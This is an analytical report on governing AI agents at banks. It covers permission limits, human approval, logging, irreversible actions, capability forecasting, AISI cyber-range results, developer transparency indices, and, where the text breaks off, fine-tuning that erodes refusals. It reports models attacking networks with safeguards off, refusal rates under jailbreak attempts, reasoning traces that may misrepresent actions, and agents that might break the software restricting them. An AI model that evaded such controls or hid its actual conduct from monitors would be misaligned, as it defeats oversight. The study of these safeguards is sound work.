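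IMDA prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt. An agent may fail to follow an instruction not to use a tool, but it cannot use a tool that the software blocks. One of the framework's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may pay. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The case studies show that companies can build such controls, but these studies are mostly the companies' own accounts and contain little evidence of how many errors the controls prevent.

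The framework still uses the lifecycle. IMDA wants organisations to set an agent's limits during planning, test it before deployment and introduce it gradually. It also suggests matching the review of each change to the risk, with a light review for prompt refinements, a full one for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. But an edited instruction can change the agent's purpose, so some prompt refinements need more than a light review.

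IMDA acknowledges that identity systems cannot yet handle all of this. They usually give fixed permissions to one user, but an agent may act for several people with different rights, or start other agents and pass some of its authority to them.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, addresses that gap among others. NIST plans to support industry-led standards with voluntary guidelines, help develop open protocols through which agents can work with other systems, and research how agents prove their identity. It began by asking for comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. The law firm Pillsbury adds that NIST announced listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, including in finance, and suggests that early participants may shape standards before they influence supervisors. The initiative gave banks no controls to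 apply at launch, but it could be useful if it produces common methods for one firm's tools to recognise another firm's agent.

### Designs and tested systems

Many research proposals for governing actions are designs that nobody has tried in a working business. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reviewed 24 papers and official documents and ran no new experiments. Their most useful contribution is a set of four questions for deciding which rules software can enforce while an agent runs:

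1. Can the software observe the event before or as it happens?
2. Is the rule clear enough to automate?
3. Can the software intervene early enough to help, without defeating the task?
4. Could someone later prove what happened?

A rule that passes the first three questions is a candidate for enforcement while the agent is running. "No refund above $100 without approval" passes all three. "Treat customers in hardship sympathetically" fails the second, so people have to judge it. A rule about how the developer gathered its training data fails the first, because that happened before the customer wrote, and the bank can deal with it only when choosing a supplier. Koch and Wellbrock therefore limit the view, since some duties don't concern any action the agent takes while running.

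Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a live inventory that controls whether agents can run. Software finds each agent's configuration files, registers the agent, tests it and monitors it. An agent without a valid status cannot operate. Its status can change automatically when the developer releases a new model version, the agent's reasoning drifts or an agent it depends on fails a test. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure stopped the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. A bank using this system could respond quickly to a real fault, but a faulty test could also shut down six services at once.

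Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose supervising an agent closely at first and relaxing that supervision as the agent proves reliable. They illustrate this with a customer-service email agent, an example they say is neither a production deployment nor an empirical evaluation.

Koch and Wellbrock cite tests of two narrower tools. ToolSafe, which checks an agent's steps before they take effect, reduced harmful tool calls by 65 percent on average. ShieldAgent caught 90.1 percent of the cases it should have caught on its own benchmark. Another study they cite found that a model's refusals in conversation do not reliably carry over to its tool calls, which is a good reason to check the calls themselves. But a 65 percent reduction leaves about a third of the harmful calls, and benchmark results may not hold for a bank's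 customers, so these tools work best as a second layer behind fixed limits.

### Whether existing rules already cover agents

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) examined eleven laws, policies and other frameworks and concluded that their definitions misdescribe agents. The EU AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose, but an agent works out its own steps, which Osmond and Jego believe the original developer inherently cannot foresee. They call NIST's 2023 framework "structurally inadequate" for auditing agents because its testing compares a fixed output with a known baseline. They would regulate what enables an agent to act, such as its instructions, its tool permissions, the isolated environments it runs in and the code that keeps it running.

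Nannini and colleagues disagree about the definitions. The Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment and whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". The Act does not define agents, but this description is technology-neutral and fits an agent that changes a repayment schedule.

Nannini and colleagues have the better argument about coverage. Osmond and Jego overstate how unpredictable agents are, and partly contradict themselves, because they also argue, when criticising the UK's data protection regulator, that an agent's purpose is strictly bound by its instructions and tools. The bank can foresee that an agent with a refund tool will sometimes pay the wrong refund, even though it cannot predict every sequence of steps.

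A law can cover agents and still be very hard for them to satisfy. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Unless a provider can trace a change, it cannot tell whether the change counts as a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues also found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. Osmond and Jego are therefore right that the rules give agent builders too little practical direction, even if new definitions are not the main remedy.

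Nannini and colleagues propose that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, then work out which laws each action triggers. For the loan-servicing agent in Ireland, part of the inventory might look like this.

| External action | System and data | People affected | EU rules to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a hardship message | Email; the customer's letter | Customer | The AI Act's duty to disclose that the sender is an AI; data protection law |
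| Look up an account | Account database; balances and payments | Customer, any joint borrower | Data protection law |
| Pay a refund | Payment system; fees and account details | Customer | Data protection law; payment and consumer rules |
| Change a repayment schedule | Loan system; income and debts | Customer, any guarantor | The AI Act's high-risk rules, if this counts as part of a credit decision |

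The inventory lists more than tools, because one database tool may support several actions that affect different people. It also shows why two agents with the same model and nearly the same code can have different legal duties. Most agents have similar designs, so Nannini and colleagues look instead at the field an agent works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects.

The bank has to write the inventory before launch and revise it whenever the agent gets a new tool, so the inventory is a lifecycle document. The inventory is much harder to complete for an agent that operates a computer through the screen. IMDA notes that such an agent can take any action a person could with a computer and browser, and nobody can list all of those.

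### Approval fatigue and the cost of logging

Approval protects customers only if the approver reads the request. Suppose the agent receives 2,000 refund requests a day and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours of staff time a day, while reviewing only the tenth that exceed the spending limit would take ten. Lowering the limit can therefore make the agent less safe if the extra reviews leave staff too little time to examine the large requests.

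Approvers who see hundreds of correct requests in a row also tend to stop looking for mistakes. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Both measures are ambiguous. An approver who rejects one request in 500 may be inattentive, or the agent may have been right the other 499 times. The bank could find out by occasionally inserting a request it knows is wrong, with the payment disabled.

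Sorting actions by risk, as the OCC also suggests, reduces the number of approvals. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, scored its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent resolves about 60 percent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10 percent.

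Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it regards them as fully reversible. But if the agent grants access by mistake, someone may read a confidential file before the company withdraws that access, and an audit two weeks later would be too late to prevent it.

In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, a user's approval of a type of command can instead last for the whole project, although the software prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious. This saves the user from constant interruptions. But it also partly returns to approving the agent in advance, so the bank would want these standing approvals to expire and to cover only minor actions.

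Logging has a similar problem. If a typical case takes eight tool calls, 2,000 cases a day produce 16,000 records, or nearly six million a year. An alarm that wrongly flags 1 percent of them creates 160 false alerts a day. IMDA advises focusing on risky actions, such as payments and database changes, and deciding in advance which alerts should stop the agent and which can wait for a scheduled review.

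Badly set alarms can be far worse than that. When Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a monitor for changes in agents' reasoning, a common way of setting its threshold made it flag roughly 90 percent of the normal agents in the highest-risk tier. Their corrected method removed the problem in the simulation. However, the monitor reads the reasoning that agents write down. IMDA warns that such text may not faithfully explain what an agent did, so a record of the agent's tool calls is firmer evidence.

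Logs of hardship cases also contain letters about illness and lost jobs. IMDA wants failure records that nobody can delete, so the bank would have to protect a growing store of sensitive data and reconcile keeping it with any legal duty to erase customers' information.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose the bank charged a customer one mistaken fee of $40. The refund tool responds slowly, so the agent sends the request three times and the customer receives $120. Each payment is under the $100 limit, and a check that looks at one action at a time would allow all three. The bank needs a rule about the total:

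R + r ≤ F

where R is the amount already refunded for this fee, r is the proposed refund and F is the original fee. On the second request, R and r are both $40, which makes $80, and the software refuses because F is only $40.

Other sequences are harder to describe with a sum. The agent may read in a letter that a customer is seriously ill and then write to the joint borrower about the new payment plan. It has permission to do both. If its letter to the borrower mentions the illness, the agent has disclosed something the customer may have wanted to keep private. To prevent this, the software would have to track where a piece of information came from and who may receive it.

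Koch and Wellbrock describe a proposal for rules that depend on the agent's path, meaning the steps it has taken so far. Such a rule takes the form

decision = f(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

The state of the organisation might include the total that the bank's agents have refunded that day. The same refund request can then get different answers depending on what came before it.

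Staff still have to anticipate which sequences of actions are dangerous. An agent with ten tools can make eight calls in 100 million different sequences, even before counting differences in the inputs to each call. Staff cannot review every sequence, so they have to write rules about general properties, such as totals, recipients and sensitive information, and they will probably miss some dangerous combinations.

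Several agents can also cause harm together while each follows its own rules. In an example from IMDA, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The first agent could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately.

### Actions that cannot be undone

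The most serious limit concerns actions that the bank can neither reverse nor compensate for. Nagaraj and Lee prove, under certain assumptions, that monitoring cannot replace prevention for such actions. They divide harm into a recoverable part, which better review and reversal can reduce almost to zero, and an irreversible part, which only prevention can reduce. Prevention here means making an action impossible, for example by withholding a permission or sending the action through a separate process outside the agent's control.

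They measure risk by the average loss in the worst 1 percent of sessions. Suppose an irreversible event happens in a share p of sessions, where p is below 1 percent, and costs at least θ. Even if review and reversal eliminate all other losses, the average loss in that worst 1 percent is at least

θ × p / 0.01

In their example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.594 percent, so the minimum loss is about $29,700, which is above the institution's limit of $2,500. More review cannot bring the loss below that limit because, in the model, review doesn't change θ or p. Many of the simulated events cost more than $50,000, and the simulated loss was about $148,000. The cheapest acceptable set of safeguards made about 99 percent of the catastrophic actions impossible, even though prevention had the highest unit cost of the three kinds of safeguard.

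The dollar amounts are illustrative, as elsewhere in Nagaraj and Lee's work. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Given that assumption, the result follows almost by definition, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that anyone applying it has to defend the assumption for each system. If review blocks a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls to (1 − q) times its original size. Review would have to block more than 98.3 percent of them to bring $148,000 below $2,500. For scale only, a check that caught 90.1 percent, as ShieldAgent did on its benchmark, would leave about $14,700.

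The assumption holds for an alert that reaches the employee a minute after a payment to another bank, but not for the $120 refund, because she sees that request before the money leaves the bank. The theorem is therefore not an argument against governing actions in general. Permission checks and fixed spending limits are preventive, since the agent cannot send $50,000 through a tool that rejects anything above $500. Logs, alerts and suspension can only limit what happens after an action. Human approval is preventive to the extent that approvers stop bad requests, so approval fatigue does much more harm when actions are irreversible than when they are reversible.

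The number of sessions matters too. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that at a million sessions a year, one of their simulated configurations would still produce about 660 irreversible events, even though it satisfied a limit of one per thousand sessions. However good the runtime controls are, a bank that cannot accept hundreds of such events has to decide at the planning stage, before launch, which actions the agent will never be able to take.

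Some irreversible actions are also part of the agent's work. If the wrong person reads a letter about a customer's lost job, the bank cannot undo the disclosure, but forbidding the agent to send letters would mean giving up most of the service. The bank can restrict the agent to the address on file, which prevents many mistakes but fails if the customer has moved.

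## Can a system's uses and capabilities be known before it is built?

When a bank decides before launch which actions its agent will never be able to take, it relies on forecasts of what people will ask the agent to do and what the agent will be able to do. Lifecycle frameworks put a risk assessment at the planning stage, and that assessment can be no more reliable than these forecasts. People who would keep the lifecycle and add controls therefore need uses and abilities to be reasonably foreseeable, but those who would govern actions at run time think they are not. The EU relies on both kinds of forecast, since it bases the duties that apply to a system on its intended purpose and those that apply to a powerful model on its capabilities.

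The scorecard's uses and capabilities are fairly easy to know before it is built. It will return a probability of default, and retraining will not enable it to do a different kind of task, such as writing a letter. The bank might later use the score for something else, such as setting credit limits, but only if somebody decided to. A foundation model, by contrast, can do many things that nobody listed when its developer planned it.

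### Three claims about unexpected abilities

People who say that an ability "emerged" in a model may mean any of three things.

| Claim | What it means | Consequence for planning |
|---|---|---|
| Not designed in | Nobody trained the model for this task in particular | The purpose statement will not mention the ability |
| Not predicted | Nobody forecast when the ability would arrive or how strong it would be | The risk assessment will be wrong about its level or date |
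| Appeared abruptly | Smaller models scored near zero and a larger one scored well | Tests of smaller models give no warning |

One claim can be true without the others. A developer might train its models on general code without intending to teach hacking, see their hacking scores rise steadily from version to version, and forecast the next score accurately. Another might deliberately train a model for mathematics and find that it performs far better than expected. A planning-stage assessment fails only when the developer cannot predict what the model will be able to do. If an ability was predictable but not designed in, the planner can still assess it, but has to look beyond the model's stated purpose.

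### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then did much better than chance. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues said that developers had not explicitly included these same tasks in pretraining, and concluded that nobody could predict the abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

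Their best example of failed prediction is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with roughly eight times the compute and without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and neither gives credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p and the answer has L tokens, then

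accuracy ≈ p^L

This is approximate because it treats errors as independent, which they are not. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to get twenty steps right in a row. Suppose seven successive versions of a model improve like this:

| Version | Accuracy per step | Success on all 20 steps | Expected successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
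| 3 | 80% | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 85% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 90% | 12% | 6.1 |
| 6 | 95% | 36% | 17.9 |
| 7 | 99% | 82% | 40.9 |

Accuracy per step rises by at most five percentage points from one version to the next. A tester who recorded only whether the full task succeeded would expect fewer than one complete success from each of the first three versions, and might conclude that the model could not do the task at all. By recording individual steps as well, the tester could anticipate the later success.

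Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. Testing on more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance.

This is a good reply to the claim of unpredictability, but the jump still matters. A repayment schedule with nineteen correct steps and one wrong step may still charge the customer the wrong amount, so the bank cares about the third column of the table. Wiblin makes a similar point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, that a straight-line trend can still produce a huge jump in practical impact. Agents also notice some of their mistakes. If version 5 corrected half of its wrong steps, its effective accuracy would be 95 percent and its success rate would triple, even if it got no more steps right on the first try.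 A forecaster would therefore also need to measure how often agents correct their mistakes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not others. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which changes continuously, and still found that performance began to rise sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

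Chance accounts for some of the remaining breakthroughs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model repeatedly with different random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. According to the survey, they trained 200 to 250 small models at each size for some tasks. Near the size where a breakthrough usually appears, some runs learned the task and others failed. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but any single run looked like a sudden success or a failure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar results from ten training runs at each of five small sizes.

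A developer normally trains its largest model only once, so if large models behave in the same way, the best possible forecast for some abilities is a probability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes how to get a warning during training by watching for an internal change that precedes the ability. In its small models, the warning came about 84 percent of the way from the start of training to the ability's appearance, which would be long after planning had ended. The method also needs a known precursor, which most worrying abilities do not yet have.

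### How well people can forecast performance

Forecasts of ordinary test scores have done fairly well. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from several thousand models on six tests to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted a curve of the form

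q(z) = y_0 + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

where z is the logarithm of the compute, y_0 is the lowest score on the curve, y_0 + L is the highest, and a and β set where and how steeply it rises. They placed the curve so that 98 percent of models would score below it. For 10²⁴ operations, it gives 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on hard mathematics problems.

They then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 percent. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept getting better results from the same compute.

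Each of these forecasts looked only about three months ahead, and Zhang and colleagues checked them only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered. The results are therefore useful to a firm planning a model of familiar size, but they don't show that anyone can predict the abilities of a model larger than all previous ones.

Other researchers forecast how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that leading models released in 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of about one to two and a half hours, and that this length doubles roughly every six months. Such forecasts are very sensitive to the doubling time. gentic.news reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a doubling time for cyber capability of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months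 by the following February. Over a year, the two estimates give growth of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

So a planner who used the November estimate would have expected less than half the growth implied by an estimate made three months later.

### Gains after training

Users can improve a system without changing the model's weights, so even a perfect forecast of the trained model would not show everything the finished system can do. An early example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues found that it beat ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more, so a developer who tried it only on small models could reasonably have dismissed it. The gain from post-training also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already near the attainable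 score on a test of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following.

A model can also do more with extra computation while it is running. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* quotes the AI Security Institute's warning about some of its tests, which limited the tokens a model could use and gave it only simple surrounding software. The institute said this "understates what models can do" with a larger token allowance and better software, but made it possible to compare models.

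A user can also spend more on repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. This matters most where one success is enough and failures have little consequence, as for an attacker working on a copy of the software. Repetition helps the loan-servicing agent much less, because a wrong repayment schedule does harm on the first attempt.

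The length of task a system can handle also depends on how reliable it must be. Flare reports results for Claude Mythos from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model succeeded 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a developer three hours, and 50 percent of the time on tasks that take sixteen. A planner who recorded "sixteen hours" without the success rate would badly mislead a bank that needs dependable work.

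### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic said that it had not trained the model for this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps to answer the separate question of whether people could have predicted Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. The tests mostly measure exploitation, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was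 about three months ahead.

Someone who had extended the trend would therefore have expected this level of ability in about November 2026, an error of seven months. That is serious for a plan whose safeguards are due in the autumn, but it does not show that forecasting is hopeless.

The index combines scores that different organisations produced under different rules, some counting one attempt and others several. The model also had two versions. The early one was close to GPT-5.5, and the stronger one, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April, was well ahead.

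The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

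The AI Security Institute's April test closely resembles the twenty-step example. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to compromise. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had ever done. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version under the same name completed it in six of ten. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders or intrusion detection.

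### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved

The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published its results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

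| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models beat it the first time it was used. The institute's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". This is better evidence against long-range forecasting than the Mythos case, because the people surprised do this work full time and had been revising their forecasts upwards all year.

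Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching. The models had no login details, but a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company. However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than they did in the test.

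The move from no successes to complete success also exaggerates how suddenly the ability arrived. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Tests with several levels of difficulty show a large improvement from a starting point well above zero. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

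| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

A planner who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Zero Energy would have had no warning that its successor could beat Zero Energy. The graded tests would have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol already had part of the ability, but probably not that its successor would win every time.

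### Uses that nobody planned

A planner with better forecasts of a model's abilities still would not know how people will use them. Wei and colleagues thought that nobody knew the full range of tasks language models could perform from a prompt. One ability can also serve opposite purposes. During a two-week exercise, AI Security Institute staff used general models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An attacker could use much the same skill to find and exploit such a mistake.

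That is one organisation's deliberate experiment, so it is weak evidence of how often real use departs from a developer's or a bank's intentions. The bank can measure this for its own agent by having staff read a random sample of 400 conversations and mark any in which a customer used the agent for something outside its approved purpose, such as tax advice. If they find none, the rule for clean test cases implies that the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, or fifteen conversations a day if the agent handles 2,000. Staff would also find uses worth approving that the bank could only have guessed at before launch.

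### What planning can settle and what needs another look

A planner can decide some matters instead of forecasting them. The bank can decide that its agent will handle only existing loans, open only the account under discussion, and never send money to another bank. These choices remain valid whether the model turns out better or worse than expected. Developers can make similar decisions about who gets access. OpenAI, for example, has GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

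Enforcing such a decision is less certain when it depends on the model's behaviour. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, the model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A missing tool is a firmer barrier than a refusal, but it works only if the agent cannot break the software that restricts it. The Zero Energy result weakens that assumption for the strongest models. The loan-servicing agent's position is quite different because its tools are narrow and its safeguards are on, but the bank should test the assumption again whenever it changes models.

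| Settle at the planning stage | Estimate, then reassess |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks and customers | What people actually use the agent for |
| Tools, accounts and data it may reach | Whether it can get around those limits |
| Actions that are never allowed | Which sequences of allowed actions cause harm |
| Budget for computation and number of attempts | How much a larger budget would improve it |
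| Events that require a new assessment | Its success rate on whole tasks and on single steps |

The bank already reruns its private tasks at regular intervals and after any change to the model, instructions or tools. It should also rerun them when it raises the computing budget. The regular reruns matter even if the model stays the same, because outsiders can discover better prompts for it. If cyber capability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold between annual reviews and about 1.6 times between quarterly ones. Few banks need to track cyber capability that closely for a loan-servicing agent, but a planning document that describes what the agent can do should at least give the model version, the test budget and the date the estimate expires.

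## Do a developer's assurances reach downstream firms and survive modification?

A bank can test its own agent and date the results, but much of what it believes about the underlying model comes from the developer. The developer may say that it tested the model for dangerous abilities, trained it to refuse certain requests and put filters around it. Dividing duties between the two firms works only if the bank receives the evidence for these assurances and they remain true after somebody changes the model.

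### What model developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

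The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

| Area | Indicators | Average score | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, compute and other resources used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, its risks and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use, monitoring and policies after release | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

The early stages score lowest, and Batzolis and colleagues argue that developers make their most consequential decisions in those stages. Some individual items matter directly to a downstream firm.

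| What a downstream firm might want to know | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Compute used for the final training run | 2 |
| Whether the developer's safety measures work | 3 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How the developer names and retires versions | 7 |
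| A log of changes | 13 |

The first row means a bank cannot tell how much of a high benchmark score reflects memorised answers. The third row affects the EU's one-third threshold, because most firms that modify a model would have to estimate the original compute or use the lower default threshold.

Companies scored much better on advice to customers, earning 75 percent of the points for items such as documentation on responsible use and recommended protections against attack. A bank can therefore usually find instructions for using a model safely, but often cannot find evidence that the instructions are sufficient.

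Developers are secretive partly by choice. IBM earned every point in the first area, and the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points there as the rest, though one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to enterprises. But IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and a developer spending far more on a single model has stronger commercial reasons to hide its methods. Wan and colleagues also cite copyright lawsuits as a reason developers stay silent about training data.

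### Whether transparency is falling

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the index in between. They kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. For example, the 2024 index gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, whereas the 2025 index requires a list of the capabilities the developer specifically optimised for after pretraining.

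According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 percent. A company that writes its own report can publish new information in it, and such information accounted for much of the index's rise in 2024.

Some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. But the 17-point drop in the average is a poor measure of how much less companies disclose. The scores also cover models that are now out of date (Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5), and they were completed before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers.

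A developer with a low public score may still inform its customers privately. A bank, for example, can obtain documents under a confidentiality agreement. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which assesses 13 organisations, model providers increasingly share information privately, and public progress is uneven. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure cannot create the trust that public disclosure does. A confidential test report would meet the bank's own needs, but it would not help the bank's customers, researchers or a small firm with too little bargaining power to get one.

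### What agent builders publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They recorded 45 facts about each agent from public information and correspondence with the developers, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test the agents, and only four companies replied with substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

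| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Enterprise workflow platforms | 13 | 66% |

A bank that doesn't build its own agent would probably buy from the last group, which discloses least. These vendors often treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates, and leave customers to set limits on what an agent may do. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, lets a business build agents from templates and run them automatically when a record changes. HubSpot says a security company tried to break into the product, but does not disclose the method or results. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, which customers cannot inspect, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use customers will find for Breeze.

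An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, though someone may have tested the agent without publishing the results. The researchers also recorded only facts about the agent, so a platform could get an empty entry even if the developer of its underlying model had published a safety report. But that report would not cover the platform's tools, memory and permissions, which let the agent change a customer's account.

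The Agent Index can't show a trend either, because its 2024 edition used different criteria for choosing agents and only nine of its fields remain unchanged. Neither index surveyed downstream firms about what they had requested and received, which would be the most direct test of whether the evidence reaches them. Wan and colleagues did find a shortage in the opposite direction, as IBM and Writer said they lack key information from their business customers about how those customers use the two companies' models.

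### Fine-tuning that weakened refusals

Suppose the bank does receive the developer's report, and it shows that the model refused nearly all harmful requests. If the bank then fine-tunes the model on its customer letters, the report describes a model that the bank no longer uses.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the replies, and the researchers counted only those with the worst grade. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such replies to about 2 percent of the requests before fine-tuning, and to almost 90 percent after fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples.

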